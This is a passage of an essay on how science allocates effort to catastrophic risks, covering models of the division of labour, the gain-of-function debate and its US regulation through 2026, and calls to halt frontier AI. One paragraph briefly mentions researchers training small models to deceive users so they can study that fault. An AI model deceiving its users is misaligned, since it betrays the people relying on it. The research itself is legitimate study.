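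In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used the same idea to explain the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was only a week behind. He treated the rule as a way of allocating effort that works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Researchers weigh a programme's chance of success against their own chance of getting the credit, so some leave the most promising programme for a less crowded one.

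### Where the model breaks down

The happy result depends on new programmes getting going quickly. Kitcher has a second version of the model in which the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up once a critical mass has gathered. Keep the same chemists and prospects, but suppose a method needs 20 people to reach its full potential. A method with n people, up to 20, then succeeds with probability

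p(3n² - 2n³/20)/20²

A chemist who switches away from crystallography on their own now has about a 0.15% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody switches and the community's chance of success stays at 60%. A split of 75 to 25 would raise it to 80%, and nobody would want to leave that split, but the chemists cannot reach it by switching one at a time. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can take a whole group along. Five people are enough in this case, because each would have a 0.625% chance if they moved together, slightly better than staying, and others would then have a reason to join them.

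Research on a mid-range risk often resembles this second case. A new field needs methods, data and trained people before it produces much, so the first researchers to enter may get few results. Kitcher's model therefore supports letting researchers choose their own problems once a field exists, but it also gives a funder a reason to pay for the first group.

The model also covers only rival routes to a single agreed goal. It doesn't address allocation between fields, such as how many people should study engineered pandemics rather than heart disease. Kitcher raises that question at the end and leaves it open, adding that the difficulty of retraining may stop people from switching fields. He also thought it would be very surprising if the existing institutions of science turned out to be the best ones.

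Later work has complicated this account. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated researchers exploring a landscape of possible approaches. Followers took paths that others had taken, while mavericks avoided them, and mixtures of the two did best in many domains. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examined how the priority rule can fall short of the good allocation he had described. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, doubted that an invisible hand can achieve a good division of labour without help from institutions inside and outside science.

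Credit does not always go to the right person, either. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's well-known model of neighbourhood segregation. James Sakoda had published a more general version one issue earlier in the same journal, yet people call it the Schelling model. Rubin and Schneider point out that prestige comes from many scientists each crediting whoever they have heard of, which favours the well connected. In their analysis, this can move the division of labour away from the best one, even when everyone tries to credit the first discoverer.

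### Soft numbers and known harms

The second argument for leaving researchers alone is that a planner may not know enough to allocate money well. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between a disease that will kill 50,000 people over the next decade and a speculative accident that would kill ten million. If the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening in that decade, its expected loss is 10,000 deaths, and spending in proportion to expected loss gives it about $17 million. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is a million deaths and the accident gets about $95 million. Both probabilities are in the mid-range, and a funder who cannot tell which is closer to the truth has no usable rule. The disease researchers, by contrast, can describe the size of their problem fairly precisely.

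Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that governments have no reliable estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers how a forecaster could justify such an estimate. An insurer can use records of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an orbit from well-tested theory, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record or theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. A good record on ordinary forecasting questions helps only if the skill carries over to rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch isn't such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

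*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as organisations slowly learned to use them. It argues that there will be time to observe many harms and respond to them, and that policy should concentrate on resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whether or not anyone predicted the cause. Much of the argument concerns how fast people put AI to use, so a jump in what the systems can do would not be enough to refute it. The argument would be harder to defend if a single system could do great damage before most organisations had adopted anything like it.

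Like the doubts about Jones's budgets, their objection is strongest against burdensome policies that depend on a particular probability, such as a ban on releasing certain models. It is weaker against research grants, which cost little, restrict nobody's freedom and can produce useful information. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce uncertainty about AI. They think safety researchers have concentrated too much on dangerous capabilities and too little on questions such as how criminals actually use AI. This is already a form of steering, although it is guided by a judgement about which evidence is missing.

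Keeping the current budget also relies on uncertain estimates. A funder who spends nothing on the speculative accident is acting as if its probability were close to zero or research on it were useless, and neither belief has better support than the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Their argument does help a funder choose between a problem with a measured remedy and one with only a worrying scenario. The known return is then a good reason to prefer the first, at least until someone proposes work on the second whose success or failure people could observe.

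### Cold and hot searches

The main reply to the first argument is that the pursuit of credit makes researchers too cautious. *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, by the philosopher Adrian Currie, distinguishes two ways of searching for a solution. A cold search methodically tries possibilities close to what the searcher already believes. A hot search jumps to distant ones, including some that look unlikely or have failed before. The terms come from physics, where molecules in a hot gas move more wildly. Someone who sees 1, 3, 5, 7 and guesses 9 is searching cold, because they are following the most obvious of the many rules that fit those four numbers.

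Dinosaur research shows how a field can reopen a question that seemed settled. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups and placed each new fossil in one or the other. In 2017 a team published a family tree with a different basic division. Critics reanalysed the evidence and recovered the old tree, but with only very weak support. Researchers can now take seriously a range of ideas about early dinosaurs that the old scheme had ruled out.

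Currie cares about how widely a community searches, and even cautious researchers can search widely as a group if they start from very different places. But several features of modern science push researchers toward similar work. Researchers depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and publications. Since the Second World War, they have also had to compete for grants by promising definite results to reviewers from their own field. In a large laboratory, a director who gambles on a strange idea puts the staff's careers at risk. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, according to an editorial in *Nature* that Currie cites, so young scientists have good reason to avoid risky projects.

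For many problems this caution does no harm, because a cold search is efficient when people know roughly where the answer lies. Currie argues that they do not know this about threats to human survival, especially those from new technology. Such events have no precedent, they involve interacting systems that nobody can isolate for study, and nobody has a complete list of the dangers. Currie calls science well adapted to a problem when its incentives encourage the kind of work the problem needs, and argues that for existential risk they encourage the wrong kind.

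Currie calls this argument informal and his list of causes speculative. He doesn't measure how cautious science is, or show that bolder searches have done better on any risk. The argument also has less force for natural pandemics than for AI, because researchers already have a fair idea of what a useful vaccine or monitoring system looks like. Careful improvement on known methods may be the right approach against natural pandemics.

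The remedies Currie mentions include grants for exploratory work, journals that publish any methodologically sound result, and trials of other ways to distribute money. None of them directs researchers towards the largest estimated harm. A planner who funded only the biggest dangers on a list would also be running a cold search, limited to dangers that somebody had already thought of. Currie and Polanyi therefore both want researchers to explore, and disagree only about whether professional standards leave enough room for it. Polanyi thought that these standards did, since they reward originality as well as conformity, and Currie thinks they no longer do.

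### Credit for a harm that never happens

Relying on credit has a further problem, which would remain even if researchers were bold. Kitcher's chemists can recognise the right answer when they see it, and the priority rule depends on this. Success in preventing a harm is harder to recognise. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of occurring and a researcher finds a way to remove it completely. In 95 cases out of 100, nothing would have happened anyway, and in the other five, nobody sees the disaster that the work prevented. Colleagues therefore cannot easily distinguish this researcher from one whose work was useless.

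Currie comes close to this point when he observes that it is sometimes hard to tell when the science of very improbable events is right. He also notes that scientists can take a risk by warning about a new technology, because money and new researchers may quickly leave a field that starts to look illegitimate. A scientist whose warning succeeds could therefore lose both colleagues and funding.

In Kitcher's model, two research programmes compete for the same prize. Suppose instead that the prizes differ and that both programmes respond quickly to extra people. Researchers then divide in proportion to each programme's chance of success multiplied by its prize. If the programmes have equal chances, but one prevents a harm and earns a tenth as much credit as the other, it will attract about nine researchers out of a hundred. The number of lives at stake changes that share only if it changes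 the prize.

Credit is less scarce when researchers can earn it for intermediate results. An astronomer who discovers an asteroid gets recognition whether or not it is heading for Earth, and a computer scientist can publish a new method for testing AI systems without waiting for a catastrophe. The chance to publish draws researchers to risks that raise publishable questions, and to the publishable parts of those risks. Dull but necessary work earns less credit. A second team that independently checks a risk estimate may do the public a great service, but the priority rule gives it little reward.

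### What researchers have chosen to study

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature on such dangers in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They linked documents that cited the same works, since shared references suggest a shared subject, and used software to sort the linked documents into clusters. After they discarded clusters on unrelated matters, such as the risk that an illness poses to one person, 1,105 documents in ten clusters remained.

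The literature grew roughly 23% a year, from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Philosophical foundations and governance dominated it before 2010. Since then the balance of topics has stayed fairly stable, though some new ones have appeared, such as how to feed people after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocks out sunlight. AI accounts for about a quarter of publications in most years, and climate change for slightly less. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are largely missing, and nuclear war has no cluster of its own.

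Jehn and colleagues trace the emphasis on AI partly to the interests of the field's early scholars, whose work later authors continued to cite. This looks like the herding Currie worries about, in a field he hoped would be adventurous. About 60% of the publications come from authors in the United States and Britain, and in some clusters a small group writes most of the papers. Researchers also respond to events. In 2020 the number of documents on pandemics rose while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, perhaps because people turned to Covid. Moving to an urgent problem can be sensible, but a field that follows the news will tend to study a mid-range risk after it has happened.

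The survey counts documents that use two phrases, which is a poor measure of research on the dangers themselves. Astronomers have studied asteroids for decades without calling them global catastrophic risks, and specialists in nuclear war had their own literature long before either phrase existed. The search also missed much technical work on AI, because researchers often publish it on online forums that the catalogue does not cover. About half of the documents it found shared too few references to join the main network, although Jehn and colleagues looked through those by hand. The missing topics therefore show which researchers use these phrases, but are only weak evidence of what science as a whole neglects.

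Researchers' curiosity only partly explains this literature. Several institutes set up to study these risks produced much of it, and donors with views about which dangers matter have supported the field. Currie's paper acknowledges a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and the survey acknowledges Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Some of the growth since 2010 may have resulted from the kind of steering that Polanyi thought impossible.

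## The case for restricting hazardous research first: gain-of-function experiments

Funding studies by expected harm and letting researchers follow their own judgement are both ways of choosing among useful studies, and both work less well when a study could itself cause the disaster. In an earlier example, a study that settled an uncertain probability was worth up to $40 million to a government. If running that study carried a one in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident, its expected cost would be $100 million, and the government should refuse it even if it required no funding.

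Some scientists want to decide which experiments are too dangerous before anyone divides the budget. Critics normally have to show why a project should stop, but these scientists want its proponents to show that it is safe enough and that no safer method would answer the same question. Virologists and their critics have argued about this since 2011, over experiments that could make a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

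Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base their standard on the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. It permits experiments that endanger life only if the benefits outweigh the risks and cannot be achieved by safer means. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, notes that critics of the experiments accept that the code was written for research on human subjects but argue that the reasons behind it apply more widely. That seems fair, because people who catch an escaped virus, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have no chance to refuse the risk.

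The critics also have an answer to Polanyi's point that nobody can foresee what research will lead to. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, agree that risky experiments may bring unexpected benefits, but the same is true of the safer work the money would otherwise support. They would compare two complete sets of influenza projects of equal cost, one with the dangerous experiments and one without, and ask whether the first is better by enough to justify the added risk.

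### What defenders expect to gain

Dangerous viruses also arise naturally. Influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years over the last century, and health agencies need to judge which of the many viruses in birds and pigs might cause the next one. *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* describes two scoring tools for this purpose, one of them the World Health Organization's, that include how well a virus spreads between ferrets. Experiments that alter a virus can show which genetic changes help it spread, and field workers can then look for those changes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent teams to Cambodia partly because samples there carried mutations that ferret experiments had identified.

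Vaccine makers also alter viruses, sometimes to make them grow faster in production, and a broad ban could unintentionally cover this work. Unclear rules might also lead researchers to avoid the whole area, including harmless and useful work, for fear of breaking them. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious disease research, argued in 2012 that the benefits of gain-of-function work outweighed its risks, though Infection Control Today reported that he also thought scientists had not done enough to make that case to the public.

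Defenders also worry that a ban would move the work instead of ending it. Suppose ten American laboratories each have a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection in a year. If a ban closes all ten, and five open in a country where the chance is 0.5%, the expected number of infections rises from 0.020 to 0.025 a year. The ban helps if fewer than four open there, so the argument depends on how much of the work would move. Lipsitch and Inglesby concede that the danger could grow if the research spread to countries with laxer standards.

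### From the ferret papers to the funding pause

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. The board first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after the papers were revised, it voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other.

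The United States had no general policy on such experiments at the time, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In January 2012 the two teams' leaders and 37 colleagues voluntarily agreed to stop for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed what to do. They extended the halt several times and chose to end it after a year, when American officials were about to issue rules for funding the work.

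The 2013 American rules set seven conditions for funding. Epstein thinks the most important was that the altered virus could arise naturally, and calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a pathogen that would never arise naturally protects nobody, and the pathogen can cause an outbreak only if someone releases it by accident or on purpose.

In 2014 leading government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax in place of killed samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that even well-funded laboratories make serious errors. A group of critics, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to making potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible risk assessment. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied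 that the work was essential and that scientists could do it safely.

In October the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. About 18 NIH projects may have met that description. Some critics wanted stronger restrictions. Salzberg (2014) asked for a permanent ban in *NSABB Public Comment*, but supported more research on influenza treatments and better surveillance.

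### Rules that caught four projects

During the pause, the government commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of the ordinary strains they came from, because records of laboratory accidents were too sparse for firm estimates of absolute risk. The advisory board drew on this work and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

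The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework along these lines in December 2017 and lifted its pause. A project needed review above the level of the funding agency if researchers could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth.

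People who had helped write the framework were surprised that the number was so low. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, most of the research was not reviewed.

The ambiguity of "gain-of-function" also confused public debate. At a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Anthony Fauci insisted that it had not. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that met the test for departmental review. Both could be right under their own definitions, and their argument could not settle whether the Covid virus came from a laboratory.

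In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate or severe disease, not just highly virulent ones, and removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, but it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein objects that researchers could now justify creating an otherwise impossible pathogen by appealing to the unknown future value of fundamental knowledge, which could justify any risk. The general reception was warmer, and Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, though he complained that the government would not publish details of the research it reviewed.

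That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described Lipsitch as cautiously supportive of the order, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop low-risk, high-value studies.

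### How likely is an escape?

The case for a ban depends on how often a laboratory would start a pandemic. An early estimate came from Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity scientist, and Edward Sylvester, a journalism professor. In 2012 they looked at 42 laboratories working with worrying viruses and assumed 0.003 releases per laboratory each year. The chance of at least one release in 13 years is then

1 - (1 - 0.003)^(42 × 13) = about 80%

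The chance of an escape passes 50% after about five and a half years, but most escapes would not start a pandemic. Klotz has since called these results out of date, according to the magazine Undark.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, used newer accident records. American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1–30%, so the chance that the ten laboratories cause a pandemic over the decade is between about 0.2% and 5%.

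Klotz and Sylvester also gave a worst case of 27%, which has received more attention than it deserves. It uses an escape rate of 2.4% a year from an official assessment of a planned animal disease facility in Kansas. Officials later cut their estimate for that facility from about 70% over 50 years to 0.11%, and a review committee called the new number far too optimistic. The two official estimates for the same building differ 600-fold, so neither is a good basis for predicting escapes from ten influenza laboratories.

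Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the same 0.2% infection rate by a 5–60% chance that the infection spreads worldwide, which gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They assumed that such a pandemic would infect 24–38% of seven billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. Their erratum corrected the resulting death toll from 2 million–1.4 billion to 20 million–1.6 billion. A year of work in one laboratory would therefore cause an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1–10% chance of starting a pandemic, which is a mid-range risk.

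Lipsitch and Inglesby described the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it could be too high or too low. Many of these laboratories have extra safeguards, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. However, the 2,044 laboratory-years include time from laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was.

### Fouchier's answer

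Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected to judging his laboratory by the average one. In Rotterdam, staff handled the viruses only through gloves attached to airtight boxes, worked in pairs with animals, and had been vaccinated against H5N1. After a suspected exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier also noted that none of the recorded American infections involved a virus.

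He then estimated how much these safeguards reduced the risk. From the absence of viral infections in 70,000 worker-years, he inferred a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that the equipment and training cut this rate tenfold, that vaccination prevented 65% of the remaining infections, and that drugs prevented 80% of those left. Under these assumptions, his laboratory of ten workers would have fewer than one infection in a million years. He also assumed that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 100 times less contagious, that quarantine would reduce the risk of spread another hundredfold, and that the ferret virus was half as transmissible as a pandemic strain. An infection would then spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

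| Estimate for one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | About 2,000-fold |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of both in a year | 0.01–0.1% | Below one in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |

The largest part of the gap between the estimates comes from the chance that an infection spreads. The estimates also differ on the infection rate, but only about a 14-fold difference there comes from reading the accident records differently and counting ten workers. The rest of that difference comes from assumptions about how well the safeguards work, and Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figure existed for individual measures.

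In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction arbitrary and said that no data supported the hundredfold reduction for quarantine. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs together would make a worker five to eight times less contagious, if the worker received the drugs in time. They also doubted that the absence of viral infections meant much, because by the rule of three, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used.

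Fouchier's estimate also assumes that safeguards fail independently, although quarantine and drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation in which 5–15% of escapes went undetected. If 5% of infections go unnoticed and then spread with the original probability of 5–60%, the average chance of spread is at least 0.25–3%, about a thousand times Fouchier's figure. The increase is smaller if he is right about vaccination and transmissibility, but the risk still cannot fall as far as he calculated. In the CDC's mistakes of 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of the laboratory believing it was harmless, so nobody who received it knew to take precautions.

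The critics' estimate could still be wrong, because a tenfold reduction in risk for a laboratory with airtight boxes might be too small. But a claim of one accident in 33 billion years needs much better evidence than a list of sensible precautions, since a single overlooked way for an accident to happen would account for most of the risk.

Fouchier also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this weakens the reason for doing the experiments. If only a quarter of the strains made in ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would drop fourfold, but three out of four warnings based on them would be false. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues compared 240 estimates of transmission in ferrets and people in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015). They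 found that transmission in ferrets explained about two-thirds of the variation between influenza subtypes in people. This supports the argument that the experiments are useful, but it also makes an enhanced strain more worrying.

If accidental and natural pandemics are equally bad, gain-of-function research would have to prevent at least as many pandemics as it causes to be justified. A natural influenza pandemic every 30 years means a chance of about 3.3% a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, ten laboratories would add 0.1–1% a year, so the research would have to prevent between 3% and 30% of natural pandemics. On Fouchier's estimate, it would have to prevent about one in 100 million.

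Gain-of-function research has not yet clearly prevented a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance, and a mutation that experts treated as a warning sign had no detectable effect in the 2009 pandemic strain. Defenders can reasonably answer that prediction may improve and that prevention is hard to observe. Still, given that record, a 3% reduction would be a large achievement.

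Even a very small probability can mean many expected deaths when the harm is this large. In a worked example, Klotz (2015) used a 0.003% chance that research at 30 laboratories would together start a pandemic within ten years. If the pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would still be 14 deaths per laboratory per year.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced case-by-case approval of the most dangerous work with a ban on federal funding. The ban applies to research that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

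- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent

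The work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Any pathogen can qualify, whereas some earlier rules covered only listed agents.

Enforcement begins with the lead researcher on every life sciences proposal, who must state in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. The institution must certify the statement under penalty of law. If researchers think a project might qualify, they and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the banned outcomes. If a banned outcome later occurs, the researcher must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours.

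A single review body for the whole government then examines the uncertain cases, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy calls this body an "independent third party", but federal funding agencies set it up and make the final decision after receiving its advice. It is more independent than a review inside the agency that wants to fund the project, but less independent than a review by people with no connection to the funder.

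Each year the body may also audit up to 25% of negative declarations, in which researchers state that their work is not dangerous. If it picked a quarter at random, a researcher who made one false declaration would have a 25% chance of being audited on it, and one who made five would have a 76% chance of being audited on at least one. But there is no minimum audit rate. Every proposal for federal life sciences money needs a declaration, and a single body would struggle to audit a quarter of them, so the real rate will probably be much lower.

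The penalties are heavy enough to influence behavior even if audits are rare. An institution or researcher can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences money for up to five years. Because the policy also makes compliance a condition of payment, a false declaration could lead to a fraud case. A virologist therefore risks much more by declaring too little than by declaring too much, and the safest course is to avoid the subject. Someone who believes the critics' estimates would consider that a good result, but it is a bad one if the abandoned research was never dangerous.

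The largest gap is privately funded work. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any such experiments paid for by others, but the policy does not prohibit them. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar rules, and warns that they could lose eligibility for future funding. The executive branch cannot ban private research by itself, so Congress would have to close the gap. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, also stays legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a federally funded researcher proposes to build such an agent.

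### Objections to the policy

Even some supporters of restriction dislike the policy's wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". That range is plausible because the policy bans the seven outcomes outright if the harm could be serious, yet reviewers are told in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits. Some reviewers could use the footnote to approve valuable experiments, while others could read the ban literally and reject nearly everything.

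Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. A commentator quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The earlier system's record of four reviews in seven years partly answers that question, because the system either had almost nothing to review or missed most of the research it should have reviewed.

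The suspended projects strengthen the complaint about overreach. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, 40 projects halted in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. A screen aimed at possible pandemics should not stop so much tuberculosis research, unless those experiments could make the disease much harder to treat.

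The suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review process. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body, 17 November for guidance to institutions, and 16 January 2027 for institutions to set up their own committees. In practice, the people who write the guidance will decide how broad the ban is, because they will have to define terms such as how likely a banned outcome must be before the risk is "substantial".

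### Two halts that scientists began

Biologists have agreed to stop hazardous work before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting bacteria might spread disease or resist antibiotics. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear. It is now consulting on a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove rules for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

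A second example is mirror life, which 38 scientists warned about in December 2024. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked that nobody create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. Huxiu reports that researchers disagree about the American funding ban that followed in 2026.

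Researchers had less to lose from either halt than from a ban on gain-of-function research. The Asilomar biologists expected to resume most of their work within months, under rules they helped to write. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so few researchers would lose a project by staying away from it. It is easier to agree on a restriction before a field has invested much in the work. By 2012, influenza researchers already had laboratories, grants and results that depended on the disputed experiments, and the two sides disagreed about whether the experiments had real benefits.

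### The same argument about frontier AI

Critics of advanced AI have asked for halts in similar terms. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading developers carried on. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities) until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement would put the burden of proof on developers, as Lipsitch and Inglesby would put it on virologists.

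On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about danger to humanity. Suing has a drawback for the campaigners, because plaintiffs in a civil case normally bear the burden of proof.

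The analogy with virology holds in several ways. Most of the people exposed to the danger have no say in the work, and the organisations doing it largely judge its safety themselves. Developers also argue, much as Fouchier did, that they must build powerful systems to learn how to protect people from them. The critics' test of safer alternatives is useful here. Some alignment researchers train small models to deceive their users so they can study the fault. This is the closest thing in AI to a gain-of-function experiment, and researchers can often answer the question with little danger by using a small model kept inside a laboratory. Developers who say they need a larger model should have to explain why.

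Restricting AI development differs greatly in practice from restricting gain-of-function research. The American pause of 2014 affected about 18 NIH projects, and the government could impose it by withholding grants. Companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a policy like that of July 2026 would miss nearly all of it. Halting AI development would also give up more benefits, because general-purpose AI is useful in many unrelated areas, while the promised benefits of enhancing influenza viruses are mainly protection against influenza.

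The worry that restrictions will push dangerous work abroad also applies to AI, and competition between companies and countries makes it stronger. But dangerous AI work might be easier to detect than dangerous virology, because training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a few people in an ordinary laboratory can alter a virus. Governments that agreed on a limit could look for large data centres, although detection would become harder if researchers found ways to train dangerous systems with much less computing power.

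The evidence about risk is weaker for AI than for virology. Virologists could argue over four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, whereas estimates of an AI catastrophe depend mainly on expert judgement. When evidence is this weak, the outcome can depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Development continues if critics must show that a system is dangerous, and stops if developers must show that it is safe. Requiring developers to show safety becomes a permanent ban unless someone states in advance what evidence would be enough. The Asilomar biologists could resume work because they had agreed on precautions for each level of danger. A proposal to pause AI would similarly need to specify tests that a developer could realistically pass.

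## How well mid-range probabilities can be measured

The three views first disagree on whether a figure such as 3% can guide how effort is allocated. People who want to allocate effort by expected harm need a probability that is at least roughly right. Those who would leave researchers alone often doubt that such a number exists. Those who would start by restricting hazardous work reply that, if there is no such number, whoever creates the danger should have to show that it is small.

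How well a mid-range probability can be measured depends on where the figure comes from. Astronomers compute the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, and biosafety specialists infer the chance of a laboratory escape from accident records. People who study AI catastrophe can't use either method, so they ask experts for their judgement.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy each run software that projects the orbits of newly found asteroids far into the future. All three found a roughly 0.05% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA.

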